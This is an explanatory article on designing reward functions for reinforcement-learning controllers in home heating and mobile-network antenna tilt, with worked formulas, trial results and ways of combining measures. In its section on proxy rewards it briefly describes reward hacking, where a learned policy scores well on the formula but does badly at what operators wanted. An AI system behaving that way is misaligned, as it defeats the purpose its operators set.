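# Designing Reward Functions for the Safe Control of Networks, Vehicles, Factories and Power Plants

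## What a reward function does in a control system

A control system, such as a thermostat, pump controller or power-plant regulator, measures a physical quantity, compares it with the value its operators want, and adjusts a machine to reduce the difference. For most of the history of automation, engineers wrote the rule for these adjustments themselves. In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program finds the rule by trial and error. It takes an action, receives a number that grades the result, and changes itself to get higher numbers later. The resulting rule is called the policy, and is now usually a neural network. The reward function is the formula that produces the grades. Designers have to express everything they want from the controller in that formula or in restrictions they build around it.

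Home heating makes a good first example, since everybody knows what a heater is for.

### One turn of the loop

The simplest heating controller is the on/off thermostat. It switches the heater on when the room falls some way below the setpoint (the target temperature) and off when the room reaches it. *From PID to Reinforcement Learning in Building HVAC Control* (Haghighat Damavandi, Papurello and colleagues, 2026) puts the usual temperature swing at 1.1 °C or more. Bringing the switch-on and switch-off temperatures closer together reduces the swing, but the heater switches more often and wears faster. Most building loops now use at least proportional-integral (PI) control, which opens a valve in proportion to the error and adds a correction that builds up for as long as the error lasts. Its behaviour is set by two numbers, the gains, which technicians choose largely by experience. They raise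 the proportional gain until the temperature starts to oscillate, then cut it by about half.

A learned controller works on the same hardware. Manjavacas, Suárez-Caro and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Heat Pump and Underfloor Heating Control*, put a trained policy in charge of the heat pump and floor heating of an occupied house in Madrid. One turn of their loop runs like this:

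1. Sensors report indoor temperatures and humidity, along with outdoor conditions such as temperature, wind and sunshine. With the hour and the date added, these readings make up the observation.
2. The policy turns the observation into an action: a water temperature for the heat pump and a position for the valve of every floor circuit.
3. The plant (the control engineer's word for the thing under control) responds. Warm water flows, the floor heats slowly, and the rooms follow with a long delay. Sun and weather act on the rooms at the same time.
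4. Half an hour later the sensors report again, and the reward function grades the interval.
5. During training, a learning algorithm uses the grade to alter the policy, so that well-graded actions become more likely.

In the real house, the team left out the last step. The policy was already fully trained and its weights stayed fixed, so the reward function affected the policy only during training, before the policy moved a real valve.

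The grade itself comes from a short formula:

r = −ω·k₁·P / √(1 + C) − (1 − ω)·k₂·C

P is the electrical power of the heat pump. C is how many degrees each room is outside its comfort band, averaged over all rooms. The factors k₁ and k₂ bring watts and degrees to a comparable size, and ω, between 0 and 1, sets the weight of energy against comfort. The team chose 0.75 for the house. Both terms are penalties, so the reward for an interval is never above zero. Because of the square root, the energy penalty applies in full when every room is inside its band but is halved when the average violation is 3 °C, which lets the controller use more power to warm the house.

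The square root also has an odd side effect. If the average violation rises slightly while power stays the same, the comfort penalty grows but the energy penalty shrinks. At ω = 0.75, close to the edge of the band, the energy penalty shrinks by more than the comfort penalty grows whenever k₁P exceeds two-thirds of k₂. A slightly colder house would then score higher than a comfortable one at equal power. Whether a policy could benefit from this depends on the scaling factors, but training maximises the formula as written, including this effect.

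### States, returns and discounting

The Markov decision process is the standard mathematical model of the loop. It consists of a set of states S, a set of actions A, a transition rule P(s′ | s, a) that gives the probability of reaching state s′ after action a in state s, a reward function R, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. A policy π(a | s) gives the probability of each action in each state.

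"Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action. A heated house satisfies this only roughly, because heat stored in the walls affects what happens next and room sensors do not measure it directly. Haghighat Damavandi and colleagues describe how designers compensate by adding recent measurements, calendar data and forecasts to the observation.

Training does not chase the next reward alone. It seeks the policy with the highest expected return, where the return is the discounted sum of all the rewards to come:

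Gₜ = rₜ₊₁ + γrₜ₊₂ + γ²rₜ₊₃ + …

*Deep Reinforcement Learning for Process Control* (Spielberg, Tulsyan and colleagues, 2020) explains that a discount factor γ makes a reward of one unit worth 1 now, γ after one time step and γ^τ after τ steps. With γ = 0, only the immediate reward counts. That would be useless for floor heating, because the electricity cost comes at once and the warmth comes later, so a reward based only on the next half hour would favour leaving the heat pump off.

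*Bridging Control, Inference, Transport, and Thermodynamics* (2026) gives another interpretation of γ, in which the run has a probability of 1 − γ of ending permanently at each step. With γ = 0.99 and half-hour steps, the average run lasts a hundred steps, or about two days. A penalty a month from now, 1,440 steps away, has a weight of about half a millionth. Years of hard use may ruin a compressor, but the breakdown will barely affect a return discounted this way. The designer has to penalize the wear as it happens or protect the compressor some other way.

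How the policy improves matters less here than what it improves towards, but actor-critic methods will come up again. *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Control* (Vernade, Eberhard and colleagues, 2026) describes them as using two networks. The actor picks the actions, and the critic estimates the return that each action will lead to. The actor then shifts towards actions with high estimates, and the critic updates its estimates for the changed actor.

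### A reward is a cost with the sign changed

This would have been familiar to a control engineer fifty years ago, because control theory has long used cost functions, which its controllers minimise. If the reward r is defined as −c, where c is the cost, minimising the expected sum of costs is the same as maximising the expected sum of rewards. The textbook case is the linear-quadratic regulator, whose cost at each step is sᵀQs + aᵀRa, where s is the deviation from the target, a is the control effort, and Q and R are matrices of weights chosen by the designer. For one room and one valve, the cost is a weighted sum of the squared temperature error and the squared effort. The Madrid reward follows the same pattern, penalising both missing the target and what it takes to reach it.

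*Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) treats designing reward functions and designing cost functions as the same problem, so experience with badly chosen cost functions also applies to reward functions.

In *Comfort as a Constraint or as a Cost in Reinforcement Learning*, Liebeskind, Bhend and colleagues (2026) tested how much the choice of control method matters once the reward formula is fixed. They gave three controllers of a simulated house in Brussels the same score, which penalised energy use plus a weight times discomfort. Two controllers used reinforcement learning, and the third used model predictive control, which recalculates its actions at every step from a model of the building. At the largest weight tested, their energy use differed by at most 2%. Replacing the weighted discomfort penalty with a strict comfort limit changed energy use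 by 7 to 33%. The test covered only one house in one simulator, and the predictive controller had perfect forecasts, but the results suggest that a team's time might be better spent on the formula than on choosing between algorithms.

Reinforcement learning researchers and control engineers demand different things of a controller. According to Vernade and colleagues, reinforcement learning grew up in simulators, where a program can fail millions of times without doing damage, while control engineers built for physical plants and put stability before optimality. A stable controller returns the system to its target after a disturbance, or at least keeps it close by. The control literature describes many designs that were optimal on paper but useless in practice because they lacked robust stability. In the linear-quadratic case, the optimal controller is provably stable because the total cost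 still to come never rises from one step to the next. Learned policies have no such built-in guarantee. Ibrahim, Mostafa and colleagues (2024), in *Comprehensive Overview of Reward Engineering and Shaping in Advancing Reinforcement Learning Applications*, note that reinforcement learning lacks inherent performance guarantees and needs extra measures to provide them.

Replacing a hand-tuned controller also removes the technician who tuned it. The technician stops raising the gain when the temperature starts to swing because everyone in the trade knows that swinging is bad, though no formula includes that knowledge. According to Haghighat Damavandi and colleagues, once a learned policy controls the valve, the reward has to provide everything that the error signal used to provide. The reward also has to reflect a good part of the technician's judgement.

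A learned policy can replace an existing PI controller, adjust its gains, choose its setpoint, or work alongside model predictive control. Even a policy that controls the equipment directly often has a simple controller beneath it that corrects any action beyond the equipment's limits. The reward function has to specify less of the desired behavior correctly when more of the existing control system stays in place.

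### Simulators and logbooks

A controller that learns by trial and error makes mistakes during training. For the Madrid house, each training run covered one heating season, from 15 November to 15 March, and the team trained the controller for 200 seasons, or about 1.15 million half-hour decisions. Doing this in a real house would have taken 200 winters, so the team used EnergyPlus, a program that simulates the physics of buildings.

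In larger systems, live training is too dangerous even when there is time for it. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the example of a network controller, which cannot deliberately overload a working backbone to find out which routes are better. *Safe Deployment of Offline Reinforcement Learning via Input Convex Action Correction* (2025) makes the same point about chemical plants, where running a half-trained policy would be unsafe and too expensive.

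Simulators, too, are always inaccurate in some respects. Manjavacas and colleagues prepared for this by randomly varying the weather and the occupants' temperature settings during training. Their policy controlled the heating in the real house from 24 March to 5 April 2026 and mostly kept the rooms within their comfort bands. But rooms often reached or exceeded the upper limit even with the heating valves fully closed, because the spring sun was warming them. The simulation had not reproduced all of that heat.

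Evidence from real buildings is still limited. Haghighat Damavandi and colleagues cite a review by Wang and Hong in which only 11% of the studies involved tests in a real building. They also describe a more encouraging case, in which an agent trained on a simplified model of a real building ran that building's heavy, slow-reacting cooling system for two months. The agent improved temperature control by 68% over the best rule-based controller without using more energy.

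The alternative is offline reinforcement learning, which *Survey and Tutorial of Reinforcement Learning Methods in Process Systems Engineering* (2025) defines as learning from a fixed set of past transitions, such as the operating history of a chemical plant, without trying anything new during training. In online learning, the program chooses actions and observes what follows, whether in a simulator or on a physical machine (*A Decade of Learning-Based Control* (2026) uses the term for both). With plant logs, engineers don't need to build a simulator, but the logs are messy. *HOFLON* (2025) points out that the recorded actions may come from any mixture of manual operation and supervisory control.

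The larger difficulty is distribution shift. If nobody ever ran a pump at full speed in hot weather, the log doesn't show what happens then, and the critic's estimate has to be extrapolated from other conditions. If that estimate is too high, it pushes the policy towards an untested action.

Policies are sometimes trained on real equipment when crashes do little damage, which is true of a bench-top rig but not of a power station. Schäfer, Krau and colleagues (2025), in *The Crucial Role of Problem Formulation in Real-World Reinforcement Learning*, used a small helicopter rig that can only tilt up and down. To spare the hardware, they worked out the reward and the training set-up in simulation before training a new policy from scratch on the rig.

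A reward function can score only what the simulator computes or the log records. If the model of a house leaves out compressor ageing, training in that model cannot penalise ageing directly, even if the owner cares about it.

### What the operator wants and what the formula scores

The owner of the Madrid house presumably wants a comfortable and healthy family, an acceptable energy bill and a heat pump that lasts. This is the true objective, though nobody has written it down in full. Engineers track performance measures related to it: degrees outside the comfort band, kilowatt-hours, humidity, carbon dioxide and the number of compressor starts. The reward includes only two of these, power and temperature. It is a proxy reward, a formula that stands in for the true objective and only partly matches it.

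The policy receives humidity readings and may use them to choose its actions, but the reward does not penalize a damp house. Humidity is therefore observed but not scored, which makes it an omitted measure. Compressor starts are also omitted, but the half-hour steps give them some protection. The team chose that interval partly because rapid switching damages heat pumps. Designers can protect a measure outside the reward in this way, by restricting when or how the policy acts, or with constraints and shields, which limit or override its actions.

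Comfort also depends on more than temperature. Haghighat Damavandi and colleagues cite a survey of two non-residential buildings in Norway in which poor air quality and lack of natural light each scored 9 out of 10 for their influence on comfort, while uncomfortable temperature scored 8.

Better algorithms do not close such gaps. Knox and colleagues observe that a performance metric ranks policies and that a different metric generally ranks them differently, so even a perfect optimiser is only as good as its metric. They also looked for research on how to measure how well a formula fits the interests of the people it affects, and as of 2021 had found none. They say designers usually train a policy, watch it and judge by eye. Ibrahim and colleagues list misalignment between the reward and the true objective as one of the field's standard pitfalls, along with reward hacking, in which a policy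 scores well on the proxy but does badly at what people wanted.

A test that relies on the same measure as the reward cannot reveal what the reward misses. Schäfer and colleagues judged their helicopter controller mainly by its average deviation from the target angle, the same quantity that their basic reward penalised. They also recorded motor voltage but left out overshoot and rise time, both common measures in control engineering. Their choice of measures is reasonable for a study of training methods, but it would make a poor acceptance test for a plant going into service.

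Anyone who designs such a controller therefore has to decide how to combine a dozen measurements in different units into one number per step. They also have to consider how optimizing that number in training will affect the measurements left out of it.

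## From network measurements to reward terms

Designers have to decide what to measure, where and for how long before they can combine a dozen measurements into one number. Mobile-phone networks are a good example because turning one antenna by a few degrees improves some of the measurements that operators track and worsens others.

A base station usually carries several antennas that point in different directions. Each phone connects to the antenna it receives most strongly, and the phones connected to one antenna make up a cell. An antenna's downtilt is the angle of its beam below the horizontal. Many antennas have remote electrical tilt, which lets engineers change this angle with a software command instead of a site visit.

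*Remote Electrical Tilt Optimization via Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Vannella, Iakovidis and colleagues, 2020) simulates antennas 32 metres high. Over flat ground, the centre of the beam from that height meets the ground about 610 metres away at a downtilt of 3°, and about 180 metres away at 10°. *Site-Specific Cell Shaping* (Xu, Wang and Liu, 2026) models the signal lost outside the centre of the beam as 12(Δ/β)² decibels, where Δ is the vertical angle between the phone and the beam's centre and β is the beam's vertical width. With a beam 7° wide, moving the antenna from 3° to 10° therefore reduces the signal to a phone 610 metres away by 12 decibels, to about a sixteenth of its previous power, while phones near the mast receive more.

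### Coverage, capacity and quality

Vannella and colleagues describe each cell by three performance measures:

- **Coverage** is how well the signal reaches the area the cell should serve. They compute it from the signal power that phones receive (reference signal received power, or RSRP) and from how often the control connection between phone and network fails.
- **Capacity** is how many phones the cell can handle at once at a reference data rate.
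- **Quality** reflects interference between the cell and its neighbours. It depends on overshooting, where a signal carries too far into other cells, and on overlapping, where several cells are similarly strong in the same place. Engineers work out both by comparing the power received from the cell with the power received from its neighbours.

A small downtilt spreads an antenna's signal over a large area, so phones there receive less power and the cell has less capacity. Increasing the downtilt concentrates the signal on a smaller area and raises capacity. But it creates a coverage hole, an area with no usable signal, if no neighbouring antenna covers the ground that the beam no longer reaches.

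Other teams use the same three words for different quantities. Eriksson Möllerstedt, Russo and Bouton (2022), in *Model Based Residual Policy Learning with Applications to Antenna Control*, measure coverage as the average logarithm of received power over the phones in a cell. Their quality measure is the average logarithm of the signal-to-interference-and-noise ratio (SINR), and their capacity measure is the average logarithm of throughput, the rate at which a phone receives data. The formulas for one phone are:

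SINR = power from its own antenna / (noise + power from all other antennas)

throughput = (cell bandwidth / number of phones in the cell) × log₂(1 + SINR)

In the second formula, tilting down raises capacity because the remaining phones have a stronger signal and share the bandwidth with fewer others.

All three averages include only the phones connected to the cell. When the antenna tilts down and a distant phone with a weak signal moves to another cell, that phone leaves the average and the "coverage" term goes up, even though the cell now covers a smaller area.

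### Which measures

In *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Common Policy for Antenna Tilt Optimization*, Mendo, Outes-Carnero and colleagues (2023) built their reward from good traffic and the congestion rate. Good traffic is the share of a cell's traffic with both received power above −108 dBm (a logarithmic unit of power) and SINR above 3 decibels. The team works at Ericsson, and its reward is one of the few that a network equipment maker has published in full.

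Thresholds make such a measure easy to explain to an operator, but they discard information. A phone just above both limits counts as much as one with a perfect signal, and a phone below them can get steadily worse without changing the result. Good traffic also misses phones in complete coverage holes, which carry no traffic and so are left out of both the good traffic and the total. Xu and colleagues avoid this problem by sampling fixed positions in the service area and measuring the share whose SINR is too low. They can do that because they calculate the signal at every position in a simulator, whereas a live network gets measurements mostly from connected phones.

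The placement of the logarithm also affects which users the reward protects. Eriksson Möllerstedt and colleagues average the logarithms of individual phones' data rates, so doubling a slow phone's rate raises the reward as much as doubling a fast one's. They chose this form to discourage the policy from giving a few users very poor service to improve service for the majority. *Coordinated Reinforcement Learning for Optimizing Mobile Networks* (2021) instead averages the data rates in each cell, takes the logarithm of each average, and adds up the results. Suppose a cell has two phones. If one gets 1 megabit per second and the other 99, the average is 50, the same as if both got 50. The second reward gives these two cases equal scores, while the first gives the equal split a much higher score. The 2021 reward therefore protects poorly served cells, but not a poorly served user inside a fast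 cell.

### Which cells

Eriksson Möllerstedt and colleagues compute each antenna's reward from its own cell only and leave coordination between antennas to later work. This reward leaves out the antenna's effect on other cells, where its signal counts as interference in the SINR of every phone.

Suppose the antenna of cell A tilts up to serve its own distant phones better. A phone in the neighbouring cell B receives 10 units of power from its own antenna, 2 units from A and 1 unit of noise, so its SINR is 10/3, or 5.2 decibels. If the tilt raises A's contribution to 5 units, the ratio falls to 10/6, or 2.2 decibels, which is below Mendo and colleagues' threshold for good quality. A reward computed only in cell A includes A's gain but not B's loss. Tilting down instead moves phones at the edge of A over to B. The average throughput in A goes up, but B has to share its bandwidth among more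 phones. Such a reward penalises neither move, and if every cell runs the same policy trained on it, the neighbours may well affect A in the same way.

The opposite extreme is a single reward for the whole network, as in the 2021 formula. A cell then can't raise its reward by shifting its problems to another. But one antenna's effect on a sum over hundreds of cells is small and hard to separate from other changes over the same period. A single controller for all the antennas would also have to choose among about 2 × 10²⁵ combinations, even with only 21 cells and 16 possible tilts per antenna. Mendo and colleagues also object that a controller built for a fixed set of cells stops being valid when the operator adds a cell or one goes out of service.

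Their own reward lies in between. For each cell they compute

M = 1 + 0.5 × (G + Gₙ − C − Cₙ)

where G is the cell's good traffic and C its congestion rate. Gₙ and Cₙ are the averages of the same quantities over the closest neighbours, weighted by how often phones served by the cell also report hearing each neighbour. The reward is the relative change in M after a tilt adjustment, multiplied by 1,000. Say a one-degree change raises a cell's good traffic from 0.70 to 0.74 and lowers the neighbours' average from 0.70 to 0.65, while congestion stays at 0.10 everywhere. M falls from 1.600 to 1.595 and the reward is about −3. The cell's own terms alone would have given a positive score. The neighbour terms are still averages, though, so serious harm to one neighbour can disappear behind small gains in several others.

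To find out how much the neighbours matter, the team trained one version of the agent with neighbour information and one without. They tested both on 300 simulated episodes in a network of 273 cells, 183 of which the agents could tilt, and compared them with a rule-based expert system. These are the average improvements after 20 steps:

| Controller | Good traffic | Traffic with good coverage | Traffic with good quality |
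|---|---|---|---|
| Expert system | 16.3% | 13.3% | 14.0% |
| Learned, without neighbours | 27.6% | 14.7% | 24.8% |
| Learned, with neighbours | 31.6% | 17.6% | 27.4% |

Neighbour information helped on every measure, but by less than one might expect from the argument above. The paper's text gives a 70% increase in the good-traffic gain, but the averages in the table give about 14%. The 70% figure is roughly the margin by which the agent without neighbour information beat the expert system. Mendo and colleagues point out that a cell's own SINR already reflects interference from its neighbours, which may be why the simpler agent did so well on quality. The experiment also removed neighbours from the agent's observations and its reward together, so its results don't show how much of the difference is due to the reward.

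### Over what time and on what scale

A reward also needs a time window. Vannella, Jeong and Proutiere (2020), in *Off-policy Learning for Remote Electrical Tilt Optimization*, aggregate the measurements since the previous tilt decision, which may come every hour or every weekday. Their 309,435 records from real 4G networks were very noisy, because people move around and demand changes regardless of antenna tilt. With an hourly window, a reward might credit a tilt change with an improvement that happened because the rush hour ended. Comparing one working day with the next removes much of this effect.

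Longer windows, however, produce fewer training examples in a given time. *Optimizing Reinforcement Learning Training over Digital Twin Enabled Multi-fidelity Networks* (2026) notes that if a base station changes its tilt only once every N time slots, each training example from the physical network takes N slots to collect. It proposes mixing these examples with data from a digital twin, a simulated copy of the network. Mendo and colleagues pre-trained entirely in simulation, on 500 episodes of 20 steps with 21 adjustable cells, or 210,000 cell decisions. A live network of 21 cells that changes tilts once a day would need 10,000 days to provide the same number.

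The discount factor sets a second time scale. Mendo and colleagues could set it to zero because the effect of a tilt change, unlike that of a change in floor heating, shows up in the next measurement. They also did not consider it acceptable to make service worse now for a later gain. As a result, their agent is not rewarded for taking a step that worsens service at first but allows a better arrangement afterwards.

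Finally, the terms need comparable sizes. Received power is around −100, SINR is a few decibels and throughput may be millions of bits per second, so throughput would dominate their sum. The simplest remedy is to scale every term to between 0 and 1, as Vannella and colleagues do in both of their studies. The scaled terms still need checking for whether a higher value means better or worse service. In the study of real 4G records, the scores are alarms, so a higher value means worse service.

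Eriksson Möllerstedt and colleagues instead ran a random policy in simulation and rescaled each measure to have a mean of about 0 and a standard deviation of about 1. This rescaling implicitly weights the measures, even though it looks neutral. If random tilting barely changes coverage but changes throughput a lot, a small absolute change in coverage will count as much as a large one in throughput. An advantage of Mendo and colleagues' relative change is that any positive reward means an improvement, and their factor of 1,000 suits the step size of their learning algorithm.

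Their reward worked less well near the best settings. When the agent kept learning in the test network, its good-traffic gain peaked at 34.0% on the 14th step and fell to 32.4% by the 20th. They suspect that most antennas had reached their best tilt by then and that small oscillations around it were spoiling what the agent had learned.

### Two live trials

Ericsson has tried rewards of this kind in working networks. Its June 2021 article *AI: enhancing customer experience in a complex 5G world* describes two trials, and all the figures are Ericsson's own.

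The first took place in Malaga, where the Spanish operator MásMóvil wanted less congestion and faster downloads at busy times. Ericsson selected 127 of the area's 267 4G cells, all in one 1,800 MHz band, for tilt control. It monitored the other cells as a benchmark and used their measurements in the rewards of their neighbours. The agent had already learned in a simulator and kept learning from the live network. It made eight rounds of changes over five weeks, and nobody filtered its decisions beforehand. Download throughput per user rose by 12% in the busy hours and congestion fell almost to zero, with a similar volume of traffic.

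This is encouraging, but the article gives no result for the benchmark cells, so readers cannot tell how much would have changed without the agent. Eight rounds in 127 cells come to at most 1,016 cell decisions, compared with 210,000 in Mendo and colleagues' simulations, so the Malaga agent must have learned mostly from the simulator.

The second trial aimed instead to reduce transmission power. Switzerland limits the power that mobile antennas may radiate, and the operator Swisscom needed to free some of its allowance for a new layer of 4G and 5G service. Ericsson chose 100 of 163 cells at 800 MHz in the Ticino region. It first lowered their transmission power, using values calculated entirely in an emulator of the network, and then adjusted their antenna tilts. After this first round, power had fallen by 10% and download throughput had risen by 12%.

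Ericsson then repeated both steps to look for the limits of the method. The total cut in radiated power reached 20%, but the throughput gain shrank to 5.5%. The article describes this as a 20% cut "while still achieving" a gain, using the original network as the baseline. Throughput was about 6% lower than after round one, so the second round gave up more than half of the gain to cut radiated power by another ten percentage points. The benefit for Swisscom was room under the legal limit, since the full 20% cut lowered the base stations' power consumption by only 3.4%.

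### From an operator's intent to a reward

Whether the second round improved on the first depends on how much the operator values saving power relative to increasing throughput. Suppose the reward is w times the percentage cut in power plus (1 − w) times the percentage gain in throughput. (This is an illustration, not Ericsson's formula.) At w = 0.3, the first round scores 11.4 and the second 9.9. At w = 0.5, the scores are 11.0 and 12.8. The second round scores higher when w is above about 0.39, but the designer cannot determine from the radio measurements whether w should be above or below that value.

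Network companies are trying to let operators state such preferences directly. An intent is a statement of what the network should achieve that leaves open how to achieve it, for instance a number of users served, a running cost and a level of energy use. Ericsson's *Accelerating reinforcement learning for intent-based RAN optimization*, from May 2024, explains the translation in an emulated 5G network:

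1. The operator enters the intent, which may contain several expectations, each with a weight for its importance.
2. The system collects detailed measurements and condenses them into a performance measure for each expectation.
3. A component called the reward handler compares these measures with the intent and computes one number for how well the network is fulfilling it.
4. The agent learns to choose actions that keep this number high over time. In this emulator it adjusts computing resources for the network's control software, not antennas.

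When the operator changes the intent, the reward handler can apply the new weights immediately, but the policy was trained with the old ones. The old weights influenced every update to the policy, and their effect cannot be removed afterwards. According to Ericsson, training has to start again from the beginning, and early in training the network may perform worse than most operators would accept. A designer could make the weights an input to the policy, but training would then have to cover every combination an operator might ask for.

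Ericsson's answer is offline learning, in which engineers recalculate the rewards in old records under the new intent and train a new policy on those records without interacting with the network. In one test, the team used data collected under one intent to train two agents, one for that intent and one for a different intent. Each agent outperformed the other on the intent it was trained for. The test was a proof of concept in an emulator, and the method works only if the old records contain the measurements needed to calculate the new rewards.

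### Learned controllers in networks since 2025

Tilt control by reinforcement learning is now a commercial product, but there is little public evidence of it running unattended. On an undated product page, Ericsson credits its tilt application with 11% more download throughput and a 7% reduction in congestion in one highly congested area. The page says the software automates the work from data collection to "actuation" but lists "Closed loop" as "No", so it is unclear how much the software may change without approval. Swisscom, which hosted the Ticino trial, was still validating a first set of Ericsson applications in February 2026, according to an Ericsson press release (2026). Those applications detect and explain faults, and the tilt application was to follow in a second phase. The Japanese operator Rakuten Mobile seems to have started using a tilt model earlier. Its chief data officer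 wrote in Rakuten Symphony's *AI models in production* (2024) that the model had been live for two years and had improved spectral efficiency, the amount of data carried per unit of radio spectrum, by 25%. He calls it an AI model, so it may not use reinforcement learning.

The larger deployments concern a faster decision called link adaptation, in which the base station chooses how quickly to send data to each phone as radio conditions change. RCR Wireless' *Ericsson, Bell Canada boost performance with AI-native link adaptation* (2025) reported a first field test with up to 20% more download throughput. In May 2026, Ericsson (2026) announced large-scale trials on the American operator T-Mobile's live traffic, with gains of up to 15% over rule-based methods. Such maximum gains can be much higher than the average. In a test on SoftBank's commercial network in Japan, described in Boursorama's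 *Ericsson et SoftBank réussissent un test pour l'IA dans la 5G*, the best throughput gain was about 50% and the average over all sites was about 10%.

The same software went into commercial service across London on BT's EE network. Voice&Data's *BT and Ericsson deploy AI scheduler across EE's London network* reports an average throughput gain of 26% with no rise in energy consumption. These systems show that operators will let a neural network make decisions on live traffic. They are weaker evidence about reward design, because the companies describe software that predicts radio conditions and do not say that they trained it on a reward. Outsiders also cannot check who benefited. TelecomTalk's *How a Software Update Made EE's London 5G Downloads 26% Faster* notes that BT published neither the speeds before and after the change nor a breakdown by neighbourhood. Downloads could have slowed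 in some streets even though the average rose by 26%.

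## Combining several measures into one number

The simplest way to combine measures is to multiply each by a weight and add the results, as in the Ticino trial, where the weight w decided between the two rounds. Designers also multiply measures together, use only the worst one, count how many pass a limit, or rank them by importance. These formulas differ in which measures the controller can sacrifice to improve others.

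In this invented example, a controller can choose among three antenna settings, each scored from 0 to 1 on coverage, capacity and quality, where 1 is best.

| Way of combining | Formula | Lopsided (1, 1, 0.1) | Uneven (0.9, 0.7, 0.4) | Even (0.6, 0.6, 0.6) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum, equal weights | Σ wᵢxᵢ | 0.70 | 0.67 | 0.60 |
| Geometric mean | (x₁x₂x₃)^(1/3) | 0.46 | 0.63 | 0.60 |
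| Minimum | min xᵢ | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| Threshold of 0.5 | number of xᵢ ≥ 0.5 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Strict priority, coverage first | compare x₁; if tied, x₂; then x₃ | best | second | worst |

The weighted sum picks the lopsided setting, the geometric mean picks the uneven one, and the minimum picks the even one.

### What each formula lets the controller trade away

In a weighted sum, a gain in one measure offsets a loss in another at a fixed rate. With equal weights, a 0.1 gain in coverage offsets a 0.1 loss in quality, whether quality falls from 0.9 to 0.8 or from 0.1 to 0.

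A geometric mean responds to percentage changes in each score. Doubling one score makes up for halving another, so the lower a score already is, the more the others must rise to offset a further one-point loss. A score of zero makes the whole reward zero. The average of logarithms that Eriksson Möllerstedt and colleagues used for data rates ranks outcomes the same way, because it is the logarithm of the geometric mean. The method only suits measures with a meaningful zero. Received power of around −100 dBm can't go into the formula unconverted, and two negative values would multiply to a positive one.

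Using the minimum of the measures as the reward prevents a high score on one from making up for a low score on another, but the reward then rises only when the worst measure improves. If the controller can't influence that measure, every action earns the same reward and the controller learns nothing.

With a threshold, as in Mendo and colleagues' "good traffic", the reward changes only when a measure crosses the limit. If the controller can't get a measure up to a limit of 0.5, it loses no reward by sacrificing that measure completely.

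Under strict priority, no gain in quality makes up for the smallest loss of coverage. With finely graded measurements, exact ties almost never happen, so the lower-ranked measures hardly ever count. Designers can avoid this by treating all values beyond some limit as equal. If any coverage of 0.6 or more is good enough and quality comes next, the even setting ranks highest.

Researchers in automated driving have developed this idea as rulebooks, which are sets of rules with a priority order. Each rule gives a planned trajectory a violation score, such as how far the car intrudes into the oncoming lane, and a score of zero means the car keeps the rule. Most trajectories cause no collision and so tie at zero on that rule, which lets lower-priority rules decide between them. A car may cross a solid line to avoid a cyclist but not to save time. The designer doesn't have to decide how many seconds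 of delay are equivalent to a collision, as they would with a weighted reward.

Rulebooks are harder to use when outcomes are uncertain. Almost every trajectory carries some tiny risk of hitting someone, and under a strict ranking of rules the car would give up any amount of progress to reduce that risk slightly. The designer then has to choose a level below which risk counts as zero, which is a judgement much like choosing a weight.

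### A balanced policy that no weights select

A weighted sum can fail to select a balanced policy whatever the weights. Suppose three policies score (10, 0), (4, 4) and (0, 10) on two measures. With weight w on the first measure and 1 − w on the second, their totals are 10w, 4 and 10(1 − w). Either w or 1 − w is at least one half, so one of the two extreme policies always totals at least 5 and beats (4, 4). Maximizing the lower of the two scores does select (4, 4), because its lower score is 4 and the other policies' is 0.

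On a graph of the three policies, (4, 4) lies below the straight line joining the extremes, so a weighted sum can't select it. A balanced policy at (6, 6) would lie above the line, and any w between 0.4 and 0.6 would select it. A designer tuning the weights will see the result jump from (0, 10) at w = 0.49 to (10, 0) at w = 0.51, and no value in between gives a compromise.

One defense of the weighted sum is that the balanced policy wasn't worth having, because a controller that alternates daily between the extreme policies averages (5, 5), which beats (4, 4) on both measures. This defense holds for many quantities where people care about the average, such as the data delivered to two districts over a month or the output of two products.

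Averaging a measure over time is wrong where harm depends on the value at each moment. A bedroom at 10 °C one night and 32 °C the next averages a comfortable 21 °C, and a water supply with no chlorine on Monday and a double dose on Tuesday has the correct average. Averaging is suitable where a good period can repair the damage done in a bad one.

The ranking of the two controllers depends on when the designer applies the minimum. If the reward function takes the minimum at every step, the alternating controller averages 0 and the balanced one 4. If each measure is averaged over the whole run before the minimum is taken, the alternating controller ranks higher, with a score of 5. Ordinary reinforcement learning adds up rewards step by step, so it takes the minimum at every step. To average first, the algorithm has to keep a separate running total for each measure.

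Even using the lowest of the measures as the reward at each step doesn't rule out a bad moment, because the return still adds up the rewards over time. A policy that scores 0 for one minute and 5 per minute for the other 59 collects 295 points in an hour, while a policy that scores a steady 4 per minute collects 240. If the minute at 0 is unacceptable, the designer needs a limit outside the reward.

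### A tilt reward with a missing minus sign

Vannella and colleagues print the reward for their simulated antennas as

r = log(1 + COV² + CAP² + QUAL²)

where COV, CAP and QUAL are the coverage, capacity and quality scores, scaled to between 0 and 1. If higher scores meant better service, this formula would encourage the controller to sacrifice one measure for the others. Scores of (0.7, 0.7, 0.7) give 0.90 and scores of (1, 1, 0.1) give 1.10, though both average 0.7. (These sums, and the worked examples that follow, are illustrations and not results from the paper.) The squares are responsible. Going from 0.9 to 1 adds 0.19 to the sum inside the logarithm, while going from 0 to 0.1 adds only 0.01.

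But the team almost certainly used a different formula. The expression inside the logarithm is never below 1, so this formula can't give a negative reward, yet the average rewards in the paper's results are all negative, from −0.562 for random tilting to −0.141 for the best policy found. *A Safe Reinforcement Learning Architecture for Antenna Tilt Optimisation* (Aumayr, Feghhi and colleagues, 2020), by the same five researchers, has a minus sign in front of the logarithm, as does *Safe RAN control* (2021). Aumayr and colleagues add that the three scores are risks, so a high value means poor service.

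With the minus sign and risk scores, the formula gives a higher reward when the same total risk is spread evenly. Three risks of 0.3 give −0.24, while one risk of 0.9 and two zeros give −0.59. The best policy's average of −0.141 corresponds to a cell with all three risks at about 0.22, and random tilting corresponds to about 0.50. Using the printed formula with risk scores would train a controller to make the service worse.

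The logarithm partly offsets the effect of squaring the risks. Raising one risk from 0 to 0.5 lowers the reward by 0.22 when the other two are at 0, but by only 0.08 when both are at 1. The controller therefore loses little reward by worsening service in a cell where it is already bad.

Aumayr and colleagues left capacity out of their plots because antenna tilt had not affected it in any of their experiments. In that simulator, the controller could therefore improve only two of the reward's three terms.

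### How DeepMind scored a plasma

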